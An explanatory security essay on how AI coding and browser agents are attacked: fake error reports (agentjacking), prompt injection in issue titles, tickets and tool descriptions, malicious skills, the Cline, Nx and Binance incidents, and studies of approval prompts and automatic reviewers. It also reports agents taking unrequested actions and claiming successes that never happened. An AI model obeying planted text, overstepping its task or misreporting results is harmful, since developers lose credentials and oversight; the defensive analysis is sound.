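A coding agent routinely reads bug reports, documentation and code, much of it written by strangers. In the same session it runs commands, often with the developer's credentials. Rashidi's July survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), points out that an attacker who misleads a model gains nothing if the software around it blocks the action. On a developer's computer, that software usually allows the action, because the agent's job includes running commands.

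A developer's credentials may also give an attacker access to private source code, cloud services and the accounts that publish new versions of a package. A malicious version reaches everyone who installs it, so one compromised developer can lead to thousands of other victims.

Developers may already have been easier to trick into running commands or installing packages than people targeted in other attacks, though. They routinely paste commands from documentation and install packages by people they have never met, so a request to do either looks less odd to them than it would to an accountant. An agent that does these things for them may therefore save the attacker less effort per victim than in other attacks, but each victim is worth more to the attacker.

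### False error reports and planted instructions

In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security described an attack it calls agentjacking. It relies on Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running websites and apps so that developers can fix the errors. Visitors' browsers must be able to send these reports, so the identifier needed to submit one is public. Tenet submitted false reports containing text that looked like Sentry's own repair advice (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*). When a developer asked an agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetched the false report and ran the attacker's code with the developer's full privileges.

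Without an agent, the attacker would have needed a developer to read the bug report, believe the advice and run the command. ClickFix is similar, but uses a fake web page instead of a bug report. In the agent version, the developer only has to ask for ordinary help, just as the employee in the EchoLeak attack only had to ask Copilot a question.

Tenet reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, agents at more than 100 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology firm, ran Tenet's harmless test code. This is stronger evidence than a demonstration on the researchers' own computers. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* also reports that telling the agents to disregard untrusted data didn't help.

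Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose Sentry identifiers an outsider could use. An attacker could expect to compromise fewer than that, because the attack also requires an agent connected to Sentry and a developer who asks it to deal with the errors. If Tenet had sent false reports to all 2,388 and exactly 100 had led to its code running, the overall success rate would be about 4%, and the 85% would apply only to the last step.

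Even as a rate for the last step, 85% is far above what Trajectory Labs measured for Claude Code and Codex a month later. Tenet may have tested different models, but it also used a different kind of attack. Trajectory Labs tried to divert agents from their users' tasks, whereas Tenet disguised its false advice as part of the task. Tenet's code was also harmless, and a model may be more likely to run code that doesn't look dangerous.

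Tenet argues that an agent, unlike a developer, can't tell whether an error report came from a real crash. The claim about developers is plausible but untested, since Tenet sent its reports to agents and didn't measure how many people would have followed the same advice. Tenet also sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents are easier to fool than developers.

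Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter. A filter can block known versions of the attack, but the agents will still read whatever gets past it. Conventional security software also does little to stop the attack, because the developer's own tool runs the command, much as the user does in ClickFix.

Strangers can plant text in many other places that coding agents read. The Jira ticket that made Cursor leak credentials worked in much the same way, and so did the instructions in source code that made GitHub Copilot act against its user. Those instructions would have worked on a person only if the person carried them out, and most people would probably have wondered why they were there. Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw with an update to Visual Studio, its programming software, but no update can remove all untrusted text from a software project.

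### Packages and add-ons that agents install

An attacker who publishes a malicious package has always needed a developer, or an automatic update tool, to install it. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the agent did this in Tenet's test, when the command in the false error report downloaded and ran a package that Tenet had placed in a public registry. Even without an attack, an agent may choose and install packages as a minor part of a longer job, so the developer may never see their names.

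The command to install a package looks the same whether the package is harmless or malicious, so an agent sees fewer signs of danger than it would in an openly destructive command. RedCode, a benchmark of more than 4,000 cases summarised by Rashidi, found that agents were more likely to reject risky actions on the operating system than code with subtle faults. A developer can't tell harmless and malicious packages apart from the command either, but might look up an unfamiliar package before installing it.

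Language models also sometimes invent the name of a package that doesn't exist. Installing it normally fails, but if an attacker has already published a malicious package under that name, the installation succeeds. When a chatbot suggests an invented name, a person still has to copy it and run the installation, and may notice that the package is only a few days old. A coding agent can invent the name and install the package in the same session. The attacker doesn't have to message anyone but must predict a name that models will invent again, so the attack takes little effort only if models repeat invented names fairly often. An agent that always checks a package's age and history could be safer than a developer in a hurry.

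Agents can use add-ons called skills, which combine code with instructions in ordinary language. A person might choose which skills to install, but some frameworks let the agent find and install them itself. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have placed large numbers of malicious skills in live marketplaces, despite the marketplaces' own checks. Much of the danger lies in the instructions, which scanners designed for code can't assess. Conventional tools missed between 89% and 100% of the threats in skills that relied on prompt injection or on corrupting an agent's memory.

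A language model that read the whole skill did better, identifying all 78 malicious skills in the researchers' test and wrongly flagging none of the 22 harmless ones. But detection ranged from 35% to 95% across four models the researchers tried in this role, so a perfect score may not be typical. Twenty-two harmless skills are also too few to rule out frequent false alarms. A model that wrongly flags 13% of harmless skills would still flag none out of 22 about 5% of the time, and in a marketplace with 10,000 harmless skills it would raise about 1,300 false alarms.

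Tools that agents reach through MCP carry a similar risk, because the agent reads a description of each tool, and that description can contain malicious instructions. Rashidi cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found signs of this attack, called tool poisoning, in 5.5% of them. A person may see only a tool's name and purpose, and approve it without reading the text that will later direct the agent.

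### Project settings and the trust question

A software project can include settings that make a programming tool run commands as soon as someone opens the project's folder. Many tools therefore ask whether the user trusts the folder before applying those settings. An attacker who shared a malicious project needed a developer to open it and answer yes.

Two flaws in Claude Code let attacks work without the user agreeing to trust the project. Rashidi confirmed both in the US National Vulnerability Database. In versions before 1.0.111, Claude Code could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust it. In versions before 2.0.65, a malicious project could also send out data before that point, including keys to Anthropic's paid services. Someone still had to start Claude Code in the attacker's folder, but declining to trust the project could come too late to prevent the attack.

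Neither flaw required the attacker to deceive a model. Claude Code acted before it had an answer, and Anthropic could correct the order in an update. The flaws in Gemini CLI and in Aider's startup commands were mistakes of the same kind. Repairs like these are more dependable than a filter on error reports because they don't require the software to determine what a piece of text is meant to do.

Even when a trust question works properly, the developer judges only the project as it is that day. If the tool never asks again, a later update can bring in new files under the old answer. Rashidi finds the same weakness in several parts of the field, where software checks a permission once and then relies on it indefinitely. For example, some add-ons keep their access after one approval. An agent can make a similar mistake within a single task by checking a file or web page and acting after its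 contents have changed. In one study with 66 tasks, a combination of defences lowered the rate of such errors only from 12% to 8%.

Hacking contests now pay for flaws in the software around the model. Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 had a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. Contestants had to attack through something an agent would handle in ordinary use, such as a web page or a project. The rules excluded attacks that only changed what the model wrote and attacks that required the user to have switched off permission checks. Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three products, although the vendors already knew about several of those in Claude Code and Codex. An attack on Codex earned $40,000.

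### What the research on containing agents leaves out

Rashidi read 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on limiting what agents can do to the systems they run on. Many proposed new defences, but few compared them. Five papers were about isolating agents and six about restricting their permissions, but none compared the two approaches on the same attacks. A company can't tell from these papers which would stop more attacks, or how much it would gain from using both.

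The designers of these defences hadn't retested them against known failures either. One such failure is that an agent can get around a denylist, which names the commands it may not run. Denylists are sometimes the main protection when nobody approves each command. Other researchers had a language model look for ways around 1,709 denylists from public projects. Depending on the type of workaround, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. A permission system that depends on such a list may therefore stop few attacks beyond those its designers anticipated.

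The proposed permission systems also depend on people writing the rules correctly. Rashidi found no study of how often people grant an agent more access than they meant to. This gap is serious because, when an attack no longer needs a click, the decision about access may be the last one a person makes before the attack.

Another gap is that two groups of researchers study checks that go out of date without citing each other. One group studies agents that act on a file after it has changed, and the other studies tools that behave differently after an agent has accepted them. Checking again immediately before acting might help with both problems.

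Finally, agents sometimes take extra actions that neither the user nor an attacker asked for. In one study, Claude Code never did this when its instructions stated the limits of the task, but did so 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed that statement. The permission systems in the survey weren't designed to stop this, because the agent may well have permission for each extra action.

Rashidi inferred several of these gaps because the papers don't cite or test one another, and didn't search exhaustively, so some of the missing comparisons may exist elsewhere.

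### Nx and the AI tools that added little

Nx, a tool for building large software projects, has over 3.5 million downloads a week, according to The Hacker News (2025). In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions that collected credentials from developers' computers and posted them to GitHub, a code-sharing site, under the victims' accounts. Kurmi (2025) reports in *s1ngularity* that these versions were available for just over five hours. Two days later the attackers used stolen credentials to make thousands of private projects public, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

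Kurmi describes this as the first documented case of malware that used victims' own AI command-line tools. The malware tried to use Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q to search for valuable files. Ordinary malware can do that search, so attackers had never needed to trick a person into doing it, and the AI tools replaced no human step.

The AI models may even have made the attack less effective. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* argues that the attackers should have written and tested the search code in advance. The models' output varied from one computer to another, their safeguards blocked some requests, and the requests probably left records with the AI companies. Wiz makes the same argument about a July 2025 attack, in which someone added instructions to Amazon Q's programming extension that were meant to make it delete users' files and cloud data. Amazon says the instructions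 didn't run successfully on customers' systems.

The attackers didn't need an agent to get in, either. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) traces the breach to a flaw in the project's automated build process, which let the attackers steal a token for publishing on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. For some developers, ordinary automation removed the human step. An extension for their code editor automatically fetched new versions of Nx, so they received a malicious version without choosing to install it. The extension's makers later removed that feature.

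### Cline and the bot that read a title

The compromise of Cline, a coding agent, is a much better example of an attacker tricking an agent instead of a person. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated the program also received OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. According to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, the attacker got the publishing token because an AI bot that sorted incoming bug reports followed an instruction in a report's title.

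Before Cline automated its sorting, anyone could write a title like that, but it had no effect unless a person acted on it. The attacker would have had to persuade an employee to run something, and a title leaves little room for that. Cline introduced the automated sorting on 21 December 2025, according to its own account of the incident, reposted by skybrian-links (2026). A title could therefore take effect without a person acting on it for about eight weeks before the unauthorised release.

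The rest of the attack was conventional. Developers installed what looked like a normal release from a publisher they trusted, and a script in the package installed OpenClaw without asking them. Packages could run such scripts long before AI agents. The agent made it cheaper to steal the token, but the attacker still relied on developers or their update tools to install the package.

The damage seems to have been small. The 4,000 figure counts downloads, which can include repeat installations and automated systems, so the number of affected developers may be lower. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline says the attack delivered no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate project. That description understates the problem, because OpenClaw is an agent with wide access to a computer, and the computer's owner never asked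 for it.

Cline released a corrected version, revoked the stolen token and changed how it publishes releases so that a stolen token should be less useful in future. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) gives the cause of the incident as "a compromised npm publish token". That is accurate, but a researcher who sorted incidents by such descriptions would count this one as a stolen credential and miss that an agent helped to steal it.

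### Binance and its internal AI tool

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is by far the largest of these incidents, and AI's role in it is the hardest to judge. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. The table uses Binance's initial findings, as reported in *Binance* (The Jerusalem Post) and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

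| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did | What they needed an employee to do |
|---|---|---|
| June | Placed a tampered developer tool in a search advert | Download the tool |
| September | Posed as an employer and sent a coding test containing malware | Take part in interviews and download the test |
| 20 October | Used the job seeker's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems | Nothing that Binance has reported |
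| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers | Nothing that Binance has reported |

The AI agent used in the 20 October attack may have spared the attackers from having to deceive two more employees, who worked closer to the money and might have been more careful. But the published accounts don't explain how the attackers used it. They may have misled it with planted text, or given it commands from an engineer's computer, as they could have done with any internal software the engineer had permission to use. If they gave it commands, they needed the agent's access but didn't have to deceive a model.

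Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the victim's own AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other elements as a poisoned package manager (a program that installs other software), a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he says. This fits Binance's finding that the attackers first got in by deceiving people.

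The employee in June wanted to install an AI coding tool but downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a package manager that developers use for all kinds of software. The same advert could have caught someone who had no interest in AI. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, gives AI a larger role. Vibe coding means having AI write software from a plain description.

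Binance replaced the first engineer's computer and changed the credentials in June, but by then the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. After the theft, it rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). Neither measure shows whether the AI tool had been misled or only misused.

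Segal also notes that an employee who becomes suspicious after a fake job interview can't report it without admitting that they were looking for another job, perhaps on a company laptop. He has no evidence that this delayed any reports at Binance, but it gives attackers a reason to keep using fake interviews even where an agent would be easier to fool.

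## Which attacks keep their old cost?

An attack that never relied on the victim doing anything gets no easier when an agent acts for the victim. Suppose a shop's server shows any order whose number it receives, without checking that the order belongs to the customer asking. An attacker can open an ordinary account and read other people's orders by submitting their order numbers. Nobody else has to open a message or approve anything, so an agent has no human step to take over. CVSS already scores such flaws as needing no user interaction. An attacker's own AI may find them faster, but that is true whether or not the victim uses an agent.

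Agents could still affect these attacks if people start using agents to reach servers. Companies are building interfaces that let an agent order goods or manage an account without opening the website. OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, for example, connects ChatGPT to shops' catalogues. An old attack would be harder to carry out this way if the interface lacked an operation the attack needs, or if the agent refused to help.

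### Forty-four old flaws behind a new interface

*The Agent in the Middle* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests both possibilities with a benchmark called Vela, which contains 44 documented vulnerabilities from twelve families of web applications. Some affected real products, including 11 in WordPress add-ons, and others came from programs built with deliberate flaws for training. Eighteen of the vulnerabilities require the attacker to control an input exactly, 15 let the attacker break rules about who may do what, and 11 involve files or other protected resources.

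Yang and colleagues tried each attack on the same server in three ways: through the application's normal web interface, with a script that called a new interface built for agents, and through an agent using that new interface for the attacker. If an attack worked on the website but failed with the script, the new interface must have stopped it. If it worked with the script but failed through the agent, the agent must have stopped it. The researchers checked the server for damage each time, because an agent can report a success that never happened. The people who designed the agent interfaces worked from legitimate tasks and never saw the vulnerability reports, so they couldn't build in defences against the known flaws.

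In the main test, Claude Code used an interface with one tool for each kind of task, and 40 of the 44 vulnerabilities (91%) remained exploitable. The script succeeded on the same 40. The other four attacks needed an operation or input that the interface didn't offer. The agent's refusals prevented none of the attacks, even when the malicious goal was explicit in the request. In four cases the agent changed a minor detail, such as a file name, and the attack still worked.

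That count is generous to the attacker because Yang and colleagues ran each request five times and counted a vulnerability as exploitable if any attempt succeeded. The agent could have refused four times out of five without lowering the 91%. The result shows that the old attacks still work through an agent, but it could hide a rise in their cost. Any rise would have to be modest, since each attempt was limited to five minutes and an attacker can ask again.

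In one of 40 cases, the agent made the attacker's job easier by working out steps the attacker hadn't specified. A training application called crAPI has a flaw that lets a customer get a refund without returning the item. The attacker's request covered only the last step, which achieves nothing alone. Claude Code first looked up the order and started the return, and the server then paid the refund. The script could do all of this too, so the agent gained no extra access. A single case doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

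Changing the agent made little difference. Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, also succeeded on 40 vulnerabilities, and Grok Build, running Grok 4.7, succeeded on 38, a gap of 4.5 percentage points. Grok Build failed on the other two because of faulty or abandoned calls, and one of them worked when the researchers doubled its budget. Grok Build also completed only 76% of its attempts at legitimate tasks, compared with 82% for Claude Code and 83% for Codex, so a company that chose it for its lower attack success rate would get a less reliable agent.

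### What a narrower interface gives up

Interface design mattered far more. Yang and colleagues tested three designs with Claude Code and counted how many of 50 legitimate workflows each one supported.

| Interface design | Vulnerabilities still exploitable | Legitimate workflows supported | Legitimate attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool for each documented operation | 42 of 44 (95%) | 46 of 50 (92%) | 89% |
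| One tool for each workflow | 40 of 44 (91%) | 42 of 50 (84%) | 82% |
| A single tool that takes a query in everyday language | 17 of 44 (39%) | 23 of 50 (46%) | 41% |

With the query design, the agent sends a sentence to the service, where a second language model matches it to one of a fixed set of operations and fills in that operation's fields. Text that doesn't fit a field isn't passed on. For instance, an attacker can't deliver a line of code through a field that accepts only a quantity.

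Much of the apparent protection came from supporting fewer workflows. Moving from the workflow design to the query design removed 23 exploitable vulnerabilities, but also 19 useful workflows. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues looked at the 21 workflows that all three designs supported, which corresponded to 17 of the vulnerabilities. Sixteen of these remained exploitable with the operation design, 15 with the workflow design and 9 with the query design. In six of the eight cases that failed with the query design, the request reached the right operation but the attacker's input was lost on the way. Claude Code failed to carry out the other two.

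A service can therefore block some attacks and still offer the task they exploit. But Claude Code completed about 89% of attempts at the workflows the query design supported, compared with around 97% for the other designs. The result also depends on how Yang and colleagues built their query system. Another team's version might pass on more of an attacker's input or less of a customer's.

None of this makes attacks harder while the normal web interface stays open, because an attacker who finds the agent interface too narrow can go back to the web interface, where all 44 attacks worked.

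### When the attacker is the agent's own user

Vela's attacker orders an agent to attack somebody else's server, but in EchoLeak and the fake shop attack, an honest user's agent acts against that user. Yang and colleagues left out prompt injection and attacks on other people's agents, so the 91% measures whether agents block old attacks, not how often an agent can replace a deceived victim. Their test software approved every action automatically because an approval prompt would have gone to the user, who in this case was the attacker.

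The 91% isn't an estimate for real services either, because the researchers chose the flaws and built the interfaces themselves. They ran each agent with its vendor's default instructions, and extra security instructions might have produced more refusals. They also didn't test agents that work through a browser.

Zenity's report on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, published on 8 October 2026, describes an attack that became easier although it had never relied on deceiving a person. AgentCore is a platform for running agents in Amazon's cloud. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, which contains a metadata service that hands out temporary credentials for other cloud services. Outsiders can't contact this service directly. With an ordinary web application, an attacker would have needed a flaw that made the server send the request for them. This is called server-side request forgery, and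 unlike the forged requests in agent browsers, it uses the server's access instead of a visitor's login.

With an agent, an outsider could get credentials by asking for them. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for fetching web addresses, then told it in a chat to collect its credentials and send them to a server they controlled. The agent did so, as did another with a command-line tool. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) also compares this to server-side request forgery. The agent was a confused deputy, and the attacker no longer had to do the technical work of finding a flaw, because the web tool was fetching addresses as intended.

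The User Interaction metric can't capture this change, because neither the old attack nor the new one needs a victim to do anything. Amazon also doesn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability, so a count of vulnerability records might not include it.

Cornelißen points out that only the first step of the attack was new, and that cloud teams have known the remaining pattern for years. The stolen credentials carried the permissions of the agent's role, and the default role covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The researchers could download other agents' code, read private conversations and retrieve keys for connected services. They could also alter other agents' long-term memory so that those agents kept taking outside instructions after the stolen credentials had expired. A narrow role would have limited the damage to the first agent.

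Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently found that AgentCore's starter toolkit created roles with broad access across an account. This supports the part of Zenity's report that most affects how much damage an attack can do.

Amazon responded that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". According to Eswar, Amazon's documentation warns that any code inside the virtual machine can obtain the role's credentials, and it advises giving an agent no more privileges than the people who use it. A public chatbot's users include strangers, so its role should have almost no access. This advice is sound, but Amazon's default role didn't follow it. Zenity reported the default role on 12 January 2026. In February, Amazon made the first step of the attack harder when newly deployed agents began to use a stricter version of the metadata service,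 but Zenity found the role unchanged on 22 June. By 29 September, Amazon had removed the role's permissions to call other agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored secrets.

Zenity attacked an agent it had built for the test. The test therefore shows that the attack was possible, but not how many companies had a public agent with both a suitable tool and the default role, or how often an agent with more careful instructions would have refused.

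### When delegation may make an attack harder

Vela's comparison of shared workflows is the best evidence that delegation can raise an attacker's cost, because it held the server, the attack and the useful task constant. Its result applies only to attackers who have to use the agent interface. The evidence for attacks on an agent's honest user is weaker and mostly indirect.

In the invented mailing from earlier, where tricking a person costs $10 per success, attacking agents costs more whenever fewer than 0.5% of them comply. Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without Claude Code's automated check. At that rate, each success in the mailing would cost about $56, more than five times the cost of tricking a person. At the 5.83% rate measured for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, each success would cost less than a dollar. An attacker who adapted the attack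 to Anthropic's latest models might pay less than $56.

An agent that has no passwords can't type one into a fake login page, but this protects the user less than it seems to. In Guardio's test with the fake bank email, Comet passed the login step back to the user. In *ScamWorld*, agents gave up passwords and card details in 2% of the scams designed to get them. That low rate is encouraging, but it may reflect the models' caution more than any lack of access, and it isn't a test of withholding passwords from an agent.

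The evidence for limiting an agent's tools is somewhat stronger. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), disclosed another AgentCore flaw, which let a caller make the agent's software run a tool directly, without the model deciding to use it. Exploiting the flaw didn't require deceiving a person or a model, and AWS fixed it by 31 July 2026 with an ordinary check on incoming requests. Even before the fix, a caller could run only the tools that the agent's owner had set up, so an agent without tools gave an attacker nothing to run. This limit didn't depend on the model to enforce it, but it would have given little protection if the agent had a command line.

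A sandbox can make an attack more expensive even if the agent complies just as often. In the invented mailing, a 5% compliance rate produced 270 successes at $1 each. If nine in ten of those agents ran in sandboxes that held nothing of value, only 27 successes would be useful, at $10 each, the same as from tricking people. In a real example, Guardio's ClickFix test, ChatGPT's download stayed in a sandbox.

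How much a sandbox helps depends on how well it works and what is inside it. The Gemini CLI flaw let an outsider run commands before the sandbox started. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports flaws in Amazon's software kit for AgentCore that could let attackers run commands inside agents' sandboxes and reach cloud credentials. In Zenity's attack, the agent's virtual machine was a kind of sandbox, but the researchers didn't have to break out of it because the credentials they obtained inside also worked on their own computer.

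## Does asking a person to approve restore the missing step?

Approval prompts make an attack depend on a person's decision again, but people who see many prompts tend to approve dangerous requests along with harmless ones. In the largest published test, they approved 86% of the dangerous commands. People did much better in a smaller test where risky requests were common and the prompts described them in plain language.

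The argument for approval prompts is good. A prompt appears after the agent has read an attacker's email but before it acts on the email, so the user can judge a specific action, which they couldn't do when they connected the agent to their mailbox. Text that misleads a model also won't necessarily mislead the person using it. In the agentjacking attack, a developer who had to approve each command could have questioned the unfamiliar package.

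If a share q of agents comply with an attack and users reject a share r of the resulting requests, the attack succeeds at this rate:

P(success) = q × (1 − r)

The value of the prompt therefore depends on r.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how often people reject a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command didn't run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured.

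Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only 6 that the reviewer allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from the reviewer's 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful.

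In the invented mailing from earlier, the attacker had 270 successes at a q of 5%. A rejection rate of 13.6% would leave 233, at $1.16 each, which is still far cheaper than tricking a person at $10. With a reviewer that blocked 89%, about 30 would remain, at about $9 each. These figures assume that the attack leads to commands as recognisable as those in the study.

With so many testers, chance could shift the result by only about two percentage points. A bigger concern is that the testers may not have behaved like ordinary users. They had no code or data of their own to protect, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so nobody could learn from a mistake. That is unusual for a test, though many real users may encounter dangerous commands just as rarely.

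The decline during sessions is harder to interpret. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer blocked in the study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

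Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, because it was announcing that automatic review would replace approval prompts as the default for many Claude Code users. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists automatic review as the built-in default for current versions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. The study doesn't show that the automatic reviewer beats an attentive expert, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

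Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatically reviewed ones, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was as serious as damaging a production system. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier tasks.

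### How often users say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic sees such high rates as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves 99.1% of the requests it receives. Approval of the planted command is much stronger evidence of inattention, because everyone should have rejected it.

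Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People engage more with plans, but a developer may reject one because they prefer a different design, so the higher rate doesn't show that developers would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

Many users also turn off some or all prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. A few involved both.

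Developers who are careful in other ways don't seem to review approval requests much more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. The survey can't show that knowing about such problems makes people less careful, and it relies on developers' descriptions of their own behaviour. Still, it gives little reason to expect that warning staff about incidents will make them read approval prompts.

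*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts a classic finding that people pay less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure, an effect psychologists call habituation. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned that approving is the right answer. Drawing on its own study of software practitioners, the paper warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. A tool that stops asking because its user always says yes could therefore treat inattentive approvals as permanent permission.

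An approval prompt also differs from the decision it is supposed to replace, so the two aren't directly comparable. People can protect themselves from a phishing email by ignoring it, and they lose nothing by doing so. At UC San Diego Health, only 31% of recipients clicked on even the most successful simulated phishing email. But ignoring an approval prompt stops people's own work, and the request comes from a tool they chose, not from a stranger.

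### Do other tests find the same thing?

No independent team appears to have repeated Anthropic's study. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed on his blog that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour, but noted that the automatic reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation, mainly of the prompt injection results that Anthropic published alongside the study.

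The closest thing to an outside replication is scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which reports on a game in which players approve or reject an agent's commands. Over 40,000 plays, players missed one in three threats. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because a game about dangerous commands leads people to look for them. The game's author concedes that several prompts were ambiguous because players lacked context. For example, the danger of reading a settings file can depend on whether the user keeps passwords in it.

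A controlled study of people outside the software industry also found better results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had participants supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Only 21% allowed a public post about their trip and 35% allowed the assistant to read private messages, but 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport.

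Yan's participants weren't protecting their own money or data either, so that alone can't explain the low rate in Anthropic's study. Yan's conditions were much easier in other ways. Participants saw only 18 requests, more than a third of which they should have questioned, and the prompts described each action in plain language. But some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were arguably helpful, whereas Anthropic's planted command was clearly dangerous.

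People also miss problems when they check an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't reveal. They fixed 28 of the 71 faults (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The faults were ordinary programming errors, not attacks, but the results suggest that asking users whether they feel sure is a poor safeguard.

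### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Watching an agent work gives a person more context than answering isolated prompts. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 22 people and 16 kinds of dark pattern, each on its own artificial website. Each person completed eight tasks alone and supervised eight recorded runs of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. The researchers counted letting the recording continue as approval and skipping the task as disagreement.

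Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show that it helped in ten, made no difference in four where everyone avoided the manipulation anyway, and made things slightly worse in two.

The improvement is partly due to Operator. In an earlier part of the study, it had avoided 11 of the designs without help and asked its user about the other five. The table shows how people did on those five, where their own decision mattered most.

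| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised as unimportant | 20% | 33% |

The average for these five rose from 33% to 54%, so people still accepted the manipulation almost half the time, even with an agent cautious enough to stop. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the results for individual designs are very uncertain.

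Supervisors often succeeded without having to recognise the trick, because they ended the task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Ending a task was easy in a study where nobody needed the purchase, but a user who had waited ten minutes for an agent to book a flight might be less willing to cancel.

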